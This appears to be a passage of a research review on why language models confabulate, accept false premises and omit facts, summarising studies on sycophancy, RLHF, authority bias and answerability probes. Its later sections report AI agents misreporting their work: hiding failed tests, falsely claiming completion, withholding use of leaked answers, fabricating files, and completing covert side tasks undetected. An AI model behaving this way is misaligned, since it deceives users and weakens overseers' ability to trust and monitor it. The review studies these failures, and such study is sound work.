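
Instruction tuning seems to make this worse, because a model trained to answer decisively is also more decisive when it is wrong. When the opening was wrong, its average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In models without instruction tuning, it stayed near 0.30 at every size.

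Information in the prompt can also interfere with a fact that the model has learned. Researchers compared this with a missing fact in an artificial task that paired made-up identifiers with codes, so they knew exactly which pairs the model had memorised. The model answered confidently both when it had never learned a pair and when the prompt contradicted one it had learned, but its activations differed. They did not settle near any memorised answer when the pair was missing, whereas a contradiction pulled them away from the right one. If the contradicting information is a user's false assumption and the model repeats it, the error is premise acceptance.

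### Does confabulation have one cause?

The evidence points to several causes. A model may lack the relevant fact, or it may rank a wrong answer above the right one. Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that come from a model's limited abilities. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt contained everything it needed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. Models also repeat falsehoods because they learned them too well from their training text.

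The most common cause may depend on the model. Yeom and colleagues cite Calderon and colleagues (2026), who found that leading models fail more often because they can't recall a fact than because they never stored it. Kazei, Ferrando and colleagues, and Ardoin and colleagues looked for internal signals in much smaller models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters), where missing facts may cause a larger share of the failures.

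Many of these errors arise partly because models answer when they should abstain, and this tendency is the best candidate for a common factor. The *H-Neurons* experiments offer evidence on whether it extends to premise acceptance. But it can't explain every error, because a model that assigns a high probability to a wrong answer would still give that answer even if guessing were penalised. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure should therefore help most when it lacks a fact, and much less when it is confidently wrong.

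Nearly all of this evidence also comes from short factual questions. The smoking habit in the telephone note is a different kind of invention, because the model had the whole transcript and did not need to recall anything about the patient. Pressure to produce a complete-looking note could be the cause, but none of these experiments tested that.

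## Why do models accept false premises?

When the model in the telephone example wrote "chest examined", it may have been unable to tell that no examination took place. It may instead have had that information but not used it, because the doctor asked about the findings, not whether there was an examination. Or it may have detected the conflict and accepted the doctor's premise anyway. These explanations predict different behaviour, and researchers can start to distinguish them by asking the model about the premise directly.

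| Explanation | Answer to a direct question about the premise | When the model accepts the premise |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the knowledge | Wrong or uncertain | However the user words the request |
| It does not check | Right | Mostly when the request is about something else |
| It defers | Right | More often when the speaker insists or has authority |

### A habit that models could learn from text

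People also accommodate false assumptions. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that listeners can come to accept a presupposition simply because someone has spoken as if it were true. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister", listeners who had never heard of a sister start to assume she exists. In an example from *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025), someone asks how old the king of France is. A listener who knows that France has no king should object, but people often avoid showing that a speaker is wrong out of politeness.

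A model that learns to continue human text could pick up this habit, because most answers accept what the question assumes. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) gives a similar explanation, based on how people converse, for why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. But imitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If models only copied people, they should check what the other person believes about as often as people do. Shaikh and colleagues (2024, cited in Lachenmaier and colleagues) found that dialogue generated by models was 77.5% less likely than human conversation to include the acts, such as clarifications, that people use to establish what they both believe.

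### Knowing a fact and correcting a question

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether models correct falsehoods that they can recognise. They asked models in German about the positions of four German parties on 38 political claims, both directly (whether a party held a position) and with loaded questions that assumed the wrong answer. For instance, a loaded question might be whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, which the party in fact supports. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 38.1% of its answers, accepted it in 41.4% and was unclear in the rest. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rejected the assumption in 20.7% and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in 10.4%.

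Lack of knowledge explains some of GPT-4o's acceptance of false premises, but not all of it. To test its knowledge, the researchers asked each direct question in a positive and a negative form, three times each. When GPT-4o got at most one of the six answers right, it accepted the loaded question's assumption on all three attempts in 85.4% of cases. When it got all six right, it rejected the assumption on all three attempts in only 52.7% of cases. When Mistral got all six direct answers right, it still most often accepted the assumption on all three attempts.

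Lachenmaier and colleagues suspect that the models avoid contradicting the user, as polite people do. GPT-4o got 89.5% of direct questions right when the correct answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no, and Mistral showed a larger gap. But a user who asks a direct question hasn't stated a belief, so the gap could also come from a general preference for "yes". The study also did not analyse the answers to loaded questions with true presuppositions, so we don't know how often the models would have disputed those. GPT-4o might have done so, since it often rejected false claims about the AfD even when its knowledge of the party's position was weak.

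A smaller experiment points more directly to a failure to check the premise. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, took 25 facts and presented a falsehood about each to Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text, in five framings. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for only one to four, depending on the framing. An assertion expresses the user's belief at least as clearly as a presupposition does, so deference alone would not predict this difference. The assertions also came with a request for the truth, which probably explains much of the difference.

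The right answer was often detectable in the model's activations even when the model gave the wrong one. Davide and Collovà translated the activations in the later layers into ranked lists of words, and found the right answer among the top ten in 25 of the model's 29 errors. That is weak evidence on its own, because the same method also turned up several other painters for a question about the Mona Lisa. They then removed from the activations the direction corresponding to the false word. The model now gave the right answer in 11 of the 25 cases and a worse one in three, while removing a random direction corrected none. In those 11 cases, at least, the model could give the right answer once the false word no longer interfered. The result comes from a single model, and 18 of the 25 cases used the same framing.

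### The same falsehood, stated more strongly

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) varied how strongly the user commits to a claim. They collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five requests that express increasing commitment to it. An accurate response to a false claim disagrees with it. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile (it is west).

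| Level | What the user does | GPT-OSS 20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: neutral | Asks whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile | 72.7% | 78.8% | 84.0% |
| 1: mild | Has heard that it is, and asks for more | 59.4% | 68.7% | 79.2% |
| 2: unequivocal | Calls it widely accepted, and asks for further evidence | 47.9% | 63.4% | 76.4% |
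| 3: writing request | Mentions credible sources, and asks for help with an article confirming it | 30.0% | 50.2% | 70.3% |
| 4: writing demand | Orders a report confirming it | 15.5% | 29.6% | 58.8% |

(The percentages are accuracy on all false claims at each level.)

Without reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, disagreed with 72.7% of false claims when the question was neutral but only 15.5% at the strongest of five levels. A lack of knowledge cannot account for this 57-point drop. The model became more likely to agree with both true and false claims. Its accuracy on true claims rose from 46.8% to 75.7% over the same levels, but this gain was only about half the loss on false claims, and its overall accuracy fell from 59.5% to 44.9%.

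The top two levels also change the task, because a user who asks for a report confirming a claim is asking for one-sided writing, and a model may supply it to follow the instruction. Levels 0 to 2 are therefore the better test of presupposition strength. From level 0 to level 2, GPT-OSS lost 24.8 points without reasoning and 15.4 with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning lost 7.6. In all three columns of the table, most of the total drop came at the top two levels, where the user asks for an article or report.

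Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, raised accuracy on the strongest false claims by 3.5 to 18.7 points in all six models tested. Even at each model's highest reasoning setting, though, accuracy was 16 to 49 points lower on the writing demand than on the neutral question. Reasoning also made neutral answers rarer, which is a drawback when a claim is only partly true. On such mixed claims, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 25.7% without reasoning to 7.9% with it. The models all date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

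To see why reasoning did not help more, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS or a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning. In most of those cases, it then made small errors while gathering support for the claim and built on them until it reached a confident wrong conclusion. In 43% of all 240 responses, the model presented evidence selectively, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, it fabricated evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

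These traces suggest that some models set out to support a false premise rather than simply failing to notice it. They also show that accepting a premise can lead to confabulation and omission, because a model that sets out to support a false claim may invent evidence for it and leave out evidence against it.

### Does preference training make models agree?

Many researchers blame post-training, and in particular the stage that adjusts a model to score well on predicted human preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when that stage increases agreement with a user's false belief. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let *r* be the predicted preference score, or reward, of an answer. In the idealised version of this training, the probability of each answer changes as follows:

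new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*)

Here β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers receive a reward of 1 while corrections receive 0. With β = 1, agreement rises to 54%, and with β = 2 it rises to 76%. If the rewards were swapped, agreement would fall to 14% with β = 1.

In general, agreement increases exactly when the average of e^(β*r*) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. The change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the original rate of agreement, so in this idealised setting preference training can increase agreement only in a model that already sometimes agrees.

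The reward gap comes from the preferences of the people who compare answers. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that a rater prefers an agreeing answer to a correction across pairs of such answers. A reward model that can represent the raters' preferences exactly gives agreeing answers a higher average reward if and only if the average log-odds is positive. Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception.

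To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts in which a user suggests or defends a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user where agreement had the higher average score, and less likely where correction did. Under the theorems, whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic overall therefore depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the gaps.

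Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and answers, comes between raw-text training and preference training. The researchers used three tests. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a right answer when the user argues for a wrong one, the Perez test counts how often it sides with the user's opinion, and ELEPHANT measures how much it overprotects the user's self-image when giving personal advice.

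| Test | Model | After raw text | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
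| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the increase on ELEPHANT. For OLMo 3, the largest single rise on the Perez test came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

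One part of ELEPHANT measures something close to premise acceptance, namely whether an answer accepts or challenges the user's framing. Models trained only on raw text already accepted the framing in 71% to 90% of responses, compared with 63% to 65% for human replies to the same kinds of posts. In OLMo 3, preference training lowered the rate. This evidence is limited because many of the raw-text models' responses were incoherent, although the rates were even higher among the coherent ones. The questions also ask for advice and have no reference answers, so some of the framings the models accepted may have been reasonable.

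Yang and colleagues also report two facts that favour the other side. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data were, on average, more sycophantic by an internal measure than the rejected ones. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from leading commercial models that had been through preference training, so the open models could have picked up its effects during fine-tuning.

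*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual measure, whether the answer changes, confuses the influence of the user's suggestion with the strength of the model's initial preference. The answer changes only if the influence is greater than the preference. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 60% and the suggested wrong option 20%. The right option's lead, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio, is ln(60/20), or about 1.1. If post-training moves the probabilities to 98% and 0.5%, the lead grows to about 5.3. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 puts the wrong option ahead in the first case but not in the second, although its influence is the same.

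Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 versions of open models from five families, using multiple-choice questions. Post-training made the lead two to twenty times larger. Models could therefore change fewer answers after post-training without giving the user's claim any less weight, so a low rate of changed answers partly reflects the larger lead.

When the wrong claim was in the same prompt as the question, it already influenced the models trained only on raw text. These models ranked speakers and wordings much as their post-trained versions did, and the direction of the difference matched in 196 of 200 comparisons. Some of this influence is not deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any answer but still had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer is B.

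By contrast, when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after the model had answered, models trained only on raw text mostly kept their right answers. Most released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and 6% to 52% of their highest-confidence ones. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency to abandon answers was strongest after fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every training stage.

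Yang and colleagues used a different kind of pushback when they found high SycEval scores in raw-text models, so their result may not conflict with this one. SycEval's rebuttals name a wrong answer, and most add an argument or a claim of authority. Llama 3.1 8B, a raw-text model tested in both studies, gave way to 59% of the SycEval rebuttals and to about half of the replies in which Yao and colleagues named a wrong answer, but it rarely gave way to a bare objection.

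The theorems are compatible with the measurements, since they give the conditions under which preference training amplifies agreement, and the stage-by-stage studies show that it often did not in these open models. The tests with a claim in the prompt are the most relevant to premise acceptance, because a false premise is part of the request from the start. They suggest that the tendency begins with raw-text training and that later stages change its strength. However, Yao and colleagues used explicit claims about multiple-choice answers, which are easier to notice than presuppositions. Most of their models, and all of those that Yang and colleagues tested, had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

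### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

If models accept claims out of deference, it should matter who makes the claim. *Authority Bias in Language Models* compared two notes that endorsed the same wrong answer to a trivia question, one attributed to a "verified source" and the other to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The source note overturned 45% to 88% of initially correct answers in seven of the eight models tested, and in most models it had more effect than the user note. OLMo 2 responded about equally to both, and neither note made Gemini 3.1 Pro follow the wrong answer more often.

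To test whether these are separate behaviours, the study looked for a direction in the activations associated with each kind of note, removed one direction at a time and measured how often the model still followed the wrong answer. A difference in strength would not show that they are separate, since one source might be more persuasive than another.

| Model | Direction removed | Change in following the source (points) | Change in following the user (points) |
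|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The separation is clear in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS. In OLMo 3.1 it holds only one way, because removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did. The results for OLMo 2 and Gemma 4 do not support the claim. In OLMo 2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona had as much effect on source deference as removing the source direction. In Gemma 4, the direction the researchers found did not reliably control the behaviour.

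A second experiment left the prompt unchanged and shifted the models' activations from the pattern typical of a source towards the pattern typical of a user. The shift removed 55% to 61% of the difference between the two notes in Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3.1.

Users sometimes influence models more than sources do. In the multiple-choice tests by Yao and colleagues, a user who insisted on an answer generally swayed models more than a professor who stated or insisted on it. The models and wordings differed, so the ranking probably depends on both. The argument for two behaviours depends on the removal experiments.

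The two behaviours also appear related, since the source and user directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 means identical). When the researchers strengthened a direction fitted only to source endorsements, GPT-OSS gave in more often to users who kept repeating a false premise. Among conversations in which it had first rejected the premise, the share in which it later gave in rose from 39% to 91%. The share rose from 45% to 63% in Qwen3.5, and the changes in the other three models were small enough to be chance. Some models may therefore have a general readiness to accept endorsed claims, along with a smaller component that depends on who endorses them. Training a model to resist mistaken users could leave it just as willing to accept a false claim from a document the user supplies.

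## Why do models leave things out?

The model in the telephone example left out a penicillin allergy that was in the transcript. It may never have registered the allergy, or it may have registered it but ranked it too low to include. It may have been able to recognise that the allergy belonged in the note, yet failed to produce it while writing. Or it may have withheld the allergy so that the doctor would not learn of it.

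Follow-up tests can help tell these routes apart. If the model cannot say whether the patient has any allergies when asked directly, it probably never registered the allergy. A correct answer proves less, because the question makes the model process the transcript again, and it may find a fact it missed the first time. If the allergy appears once the doctor allows a longer note, the model more likely ranked it low. Withholding should depend on whether the model has a reason to leave the allergy out.

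Experiments best support the explanation that models recognise something but do not produce it, although these experiments used images, word lists and trivia, not notes. Evidence of withholding comes mostly from models that carry out long tasks and then report on them. The other two explanations are plausible but have weaker support.

### Facts that a model misses or ranks low

*Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) found that at least 70% of the summaries in its tests left out key information. The missing utterances came from random positions in the dialogue, whatever its length or subject. If models lost track of certain parts of a long text, such as the middle, they would have left out more from those parts. Position therefore does not seem to determine what models leave out, at least in models from 2022, though they could still have failed to register facts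 for other reasons.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the idea that models rank facts. It compared summaries of different lengths by checking which questions each one still answered. In summaries of clinical trials, information dropped out in a clear order as the summaries got shorter. The order did not depend only on how common each kind of information was. For example, only 26% of the trial documents mentioned adverse effects, but the summaries covered them consistently.

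A summary should leave out low-ranked facts, and leaving one out counts as an omission only if the task required it. The study also infers the ranking from what the summaries contain, so it cannot show whether a particular fact is missing because the model ranked it low or because the model never registered it.

### Objects that a model attends to but denies

*Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that omission and fabrication have different causes. The paper studies models that answer questions about images. Here, an omission means missing an object in the image, and a fabrication means reporting an object that isn't there.

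In an example of omission from Si and colleagues, a person in a picture is holding a spoon, but the model answers that there is no spoon. Some of the model's attention heads (components that each direct attention to parts of the input) reliably locate the object a question is about, and these heads had attended to the spoon. This is evidence against the usual explanation, that the spoon is too small for the model to detect. Si and colleagues conclude that the model captured the spoon's features but assigned them too little confidence when it turned them into words.

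In one example of a fabrication, the picture shows a toilet but no sink, and the model's output mentions both. Toilets and sinks often appear together in training data, so the model may have learned to treat part of a toilet as evidence of a sink.

When the researchers then strengthened attention in the regions that already received the most, the model answered "yes" more often. Strengthening it in the regions that received little led to more "no" answers. Both effects occurred whether or not the object was present, and whether or not the model's original answer was right.

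This result complicates the claim of two causes. The evidence is too weak for the spoon and spurious for the sink, but the same adjustment can make the model more likely to answer "yes" in both cases, which reduces omissions and adds fabrications. The two errors therefore seem to share a final decision, whose threshold affects the balance between them.

Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), an existing remedy for hallucination, shows this trade-off. It aims to reduce the influence of expectations that do not depend on the image by comparing the model's outputs for the original image and a distorted copy. Si and colleagues tested VCD, two other published remedies (SID and MemVR) and their own, Visual Potential Field Calibration (VPFC), on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects.

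| Method | Accuracy, random absent objects | Accuracy, common absent objects | Accuracy, likely absent objects | Sentences with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.1% | 84.8% | 83.6% | 50.2% | 15.6% |
| VCD | 88.4% | 85.7% | 79.3% | 54.8% | 16.5% |
| SID | 87.5% | 85.2% | 80.9% | 49.2% | 15.1% |
| MemVR | 88.5% | 86.1% | 79.2% | 51.2% | 15.9% |
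| VPFC | 89.8% | 87.6% | 85.8% | 46.8% | 13.8% |

(The accuracy columns are for LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. "Likely" absent objects are ones that often occur with the objects in the picture. The last two columns come from CHAIR, a test that uses free descriptions of 500 images.)

Si and colleagues plot how VCD changed each kind of error but do not print the numbers. These can be roughly estimated from their reported scores, which include F1, a combination of precision and recall. If half the questions are about objects that are present, as is usual for POPE, LLaVA-1.5 originally denied about 24% of present objects and affirmed about 9% of absent but likely ones. With VCD, both rates were about 21%. For random absent objects, the same calculation gives VCD an impossible rate slightly below zero, so these estimates are only approximate.

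VPFC finds the centre of the quarter of image patches that receive the most attention. It slightly strengthens attention in a square around that centre, records how the activations change, and adds four times that change while the model answers. If the object is present, the high-attention patches tend to cluster, so the square covers them and pushes the model towards "yes". If the object is absent, the patches are scattered, so the square also includes low-attention regions, which push the model towards "no".

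By the same rough estimate, LLaVA-1.5 with VPFC answered no for 22% of present objects and yes for 6% of likely absent ones, so both error rates fell. In Qwen-VL, the second model, VPFC raised accuracy on questions about likely absent objects from 82.5% to 84.5%, while VCD lowered it to 79.8%. When the researchers strengthened the high-attention patches directly, without using their centre, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on those questions fell below its original level. The gain therefore seems to come from how tightly the attention clusters, which is evidence of whether the object is present.

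The evidence that this explains omissions in text is weak. Answering "no" to a question about a visible spoon is a false statement, so in a written note it would count as a commission error rather than an omission. CHAIR uses free descriptions but counts only invented objects, so it would not detect a spoon that the description left out. Most of the analysis uses one 7-billion-parameter model, and the spoon and the sink are individual examples. Si and colleagues do not report how many of the model's errors fit either explanation, and they did not test text-only tasks.

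### Recognising an item but not listing it

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a comparable gap in text. They gave models 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed every word that fitted the rule. The prompt contained everything the models needed, so missing knowledge could not explain a failure.

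The researchers scored both tasks with F1, which falls when a model leaves out a valid word or includes a wrong one. F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing between the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The models could state the rule. When three of them wrote it as a short program and the researchers ran the program on the same words, F1 was at least 0.978.

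Models may leave things out because they write a list one item at a time and stop too early. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced the list with a form that had a checkbox for every word. F1 improved by between 0.02 and 0.13 but stayed well below the judging score, so stopping too early does not fully explain the omissions.

Many of the errors were also wrong words that the models included. In one comparison of 7-billion-parameter models, an average of 4.89 words fitted the rule, but the models listed between 5.49 and 8.50 on average and still missed right ones. The longest lists came from a model trained only on raw text, which scored about the same as its instruction-tuned version when both received the same prompt (0.384 and 0.382). Training models to be brief therefore does not explain the gap, at least at this size.

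Reasoning before answering nearly closed the gap for the newer GPT-5.1, raising its listing score from 0.67 to 0.98. Reasoning let it apply the rule to each word before writing the list. A note-writing model could do something similar if the doctor gave it a checklist that included allergies. But many tasks have no such rule. When models wrote tests to decide whether programs were correct, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1.

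Those program tests also show that an invention can cause an omission. The tests written by Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. For the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% of the test suites ran properly but rejected a reference solution because the model had stated the wrong expected outputs. These false claims about what a correct program should do left correct programs out of the accepted set.

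Models were also poor at restoring missing items when they reviewed a finished list. Chen and colleagues took 240 answer keys, each a list of words with a given meaning, and either added two wrong words or removed two valid ones. They then asked models to correct the keys.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Unsupported additions per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
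| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model restored more missing words, but it also added far more words to keys that were already correct. Some of those additions may have been valid, because the reference list, WordNet, lacks some real synonyms. The researchers therefore repeated the test with GPT-5.1 and the word rules, where they could compute the complete answer. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of wrong words and restored 64% of missing ones, but it also proposed additions to 54% of correct keys and removals from 64%. After subtracting these false-alarm rates, its advantage was 30 points for catching wrong words and 9 points for restoring missing ones, and the 9-point advantage could be due to chance.

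Models that judge clinical notes show a similar imbalance, and *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models struggle to notice text that has been removed from a document. This difficulty could stop a model from correcting its own omissions, whatever caused them.

Models also fail to produce facts they learned in training. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text before it in the original article. By this measure, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When answering without reasoning, however, these models could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them across questions with different wordings and directions.

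Recognition was often easier than recall. Models did worse when a question reversed the order in which the article had presented the fact, but not when they could choose from a list of answers. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. In an extreme case from *Inside-Out* (2025), a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

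Each of these questions asked for one fact, so a failure usually led to a wrong answer instead of a gap. The same weakness could cause an omission when the model writes a list and a confabulation when it has to answer a question.

### Failures missing from agents' reports

An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps, for example by editing code and running tests. The user often sees only the final report, and so can easily miss a failure that the report leaves out.

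Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes a test of these reports. The model has to summarise coding work from a record that contains failures, such as failing tests, missing features or unapproved design decisions. Some requests are neutral and others begin with praise, such as "Looks like you did a great job!", but none asks whether anything went wrong. Digital Applied's (2026) analysis of the card reports that Fable 5 failed to disclose the problems in 4.6% of cases, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 4.8 gave a figure of 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview.

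This test measures both omissions and false statements. A summary counts as a failure if it doesn't disclose to the user what went wrong. If the tests had failed, "I added the login page" and "I added the login page and all tests pass" would both count, though only the second makes a false claim about the tests. Anthropic calls the result a dishonesty rate, but "non-disclosure rate" is more precise. The rate doesn't show how often summaries only omitted the problem.

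The rates are also a poor guide to how often models leave failures out in ordinary use. Anthropic chose records in which an earlier model had misled the user, and these were shorter than the records in which Anthropic had seen similar failures in practice. The improvement since Sonnet 4.6 is large, but it was measured on a short, artificial task.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) counted false and unsupported claims instead. Of 435 reports from real coding sessions, 37.24% contained at least one. A report that left out a failed test but made no false or unsupported claim would not have been counted, so this is not an omission rate either.

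In one of the study's examples, an agent claimed to have fixed a missing database table, but the error remained. The agent re-examined its code only after the user complained, and found that the code was discarding every instruction meant to create the tables. The agent had apparently missed the bug, so its first report could not have disclosed it.

### Withholding and oversight

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. By this definition, an agent that missed a bug, or noticed it but left it out because it was concentrating on something else, has not deceived anyone, because it did not omit the bug in order to create or maintain a false belief.

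In its card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic argues that early Claude models failed to mention important information because they did not notice it, while recent ones increasingly notice it and still do not mention it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model receives data with some broken measurements and code that handles them badly, for instance by recording them as 0. The most common failure was to notice that the method was questionable and report the resulting numbers anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model to avoid this error completely. Such failures may not be deliberate, even though the model noticed the problem. Anthropic suggests that the model may be too focused on its task, or that adjusting to the new information would be inconvenient.

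The strongest evidence of withholding comes from a test in which Anthropic let models come across leaked answers while solving problems on its internal systems. When asked directly, models that had seen a leak admitted it in the vast majority of cases, so they still had access to the information. But when the instructions described using leaked answers as "cheating", every Claude model tested became less likely to mention them in its final explanation. Forgetting alone would not explain that change. Mythos 5 also failed to report leaks in about 25% of episodes in which the instructions explicitly told it to report them.

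Even here, the motive is uncertain. Anthropic found only a few cases in which a model reasoned about obscuring what it had seen, and describes them as relatively benign. For example, some models reasoned about how to "ignore" the leaked data. The label may also have led some models to stop relying on the leak, which would have given them less reason to mention it when explaining their answer.

*DecepEval* (2026) uses a similar comparison on a larger scale. Each of its 1,532 test cases has a neutral version and a second version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. If a model misleads the user only in the second version, lack of ability is probably not the reason. Deception increased in the second version across the nine models tested, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral one. The benchmark covers deception in general, so the increase does not show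 how often models stayed silent and how often they lied.

Concealment and invention can also occur together. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents tasks that they could not complete as intended, for example because information was unavailable. Agents based on 11 models guessed results, switched to other sources or fabricated files, and did not report it. An agent that invents a file and does not mention the original failure commits both a confabulation and an omission. Instructions meant to prevent this behaviour reduced it only slightly.

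More recent results from Anthropic are mixed. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models did, and that monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. But Mythos 5.1 was also among the models Anthropic had tested that were most capable of completing covert side tasks undetected, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

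## Can a model's internal state separate a wrong answer from a faulty question?

A model that says a hospital opened in 1962, when it opened in 1926, has given a wrong answer to a good question. A model that reports a clear chest after a telephone call, when nobody could have examined the patient's chest, has answered a question that had no answer. If one signal marked both mistakes, a single detector could catch them. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner looked for such a signal in five small models and found that the usual one, the model's confidence in its answer, mostly catches wrong answers to good questions. A probe catches faulty questions, but much less reliably on real users' questions than on the benchmark where it did best.

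### Earlier evidence that models register unanswerable questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguished two estimates a model can make about itself. P(True) is the probability it gives that an answer it has proposed is right. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it gives that it will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. Both were informative in models of up to 52 billion parameters, and P(True) improved with size. But a low P(IK) doesn't show whether the model lacks a fact or the question has no answer.

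In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. The models often answered even when it did not. On the SQuAD 2.0 dataset, the responses of the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2 identified unanswerable questions with an F1 score of 46.3, while a probe on its activations scored 90.4. Erasing the signal that the probe used made the model worse at declining to answer, so the model had been making some use of that signal. A hint in the prompt that the question might be unanswerable raised the model's own F1 score to 92.3, about as high as the probe's.

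Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found single directions in the activations that separated answerable from unanswerable questions and transferred better to other datasets than a trained classifier did. Using these directions to steer models was much less selective than using them to classify questions. At the highest steering strength, models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones.

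Wagner credits these studies with showing that activations carry information about answerability. *Two Axes* adds a comparison between wrong answers to good questions and answers to unanswerable ones, using the same models and signals for both.

### Three classes and four readouts

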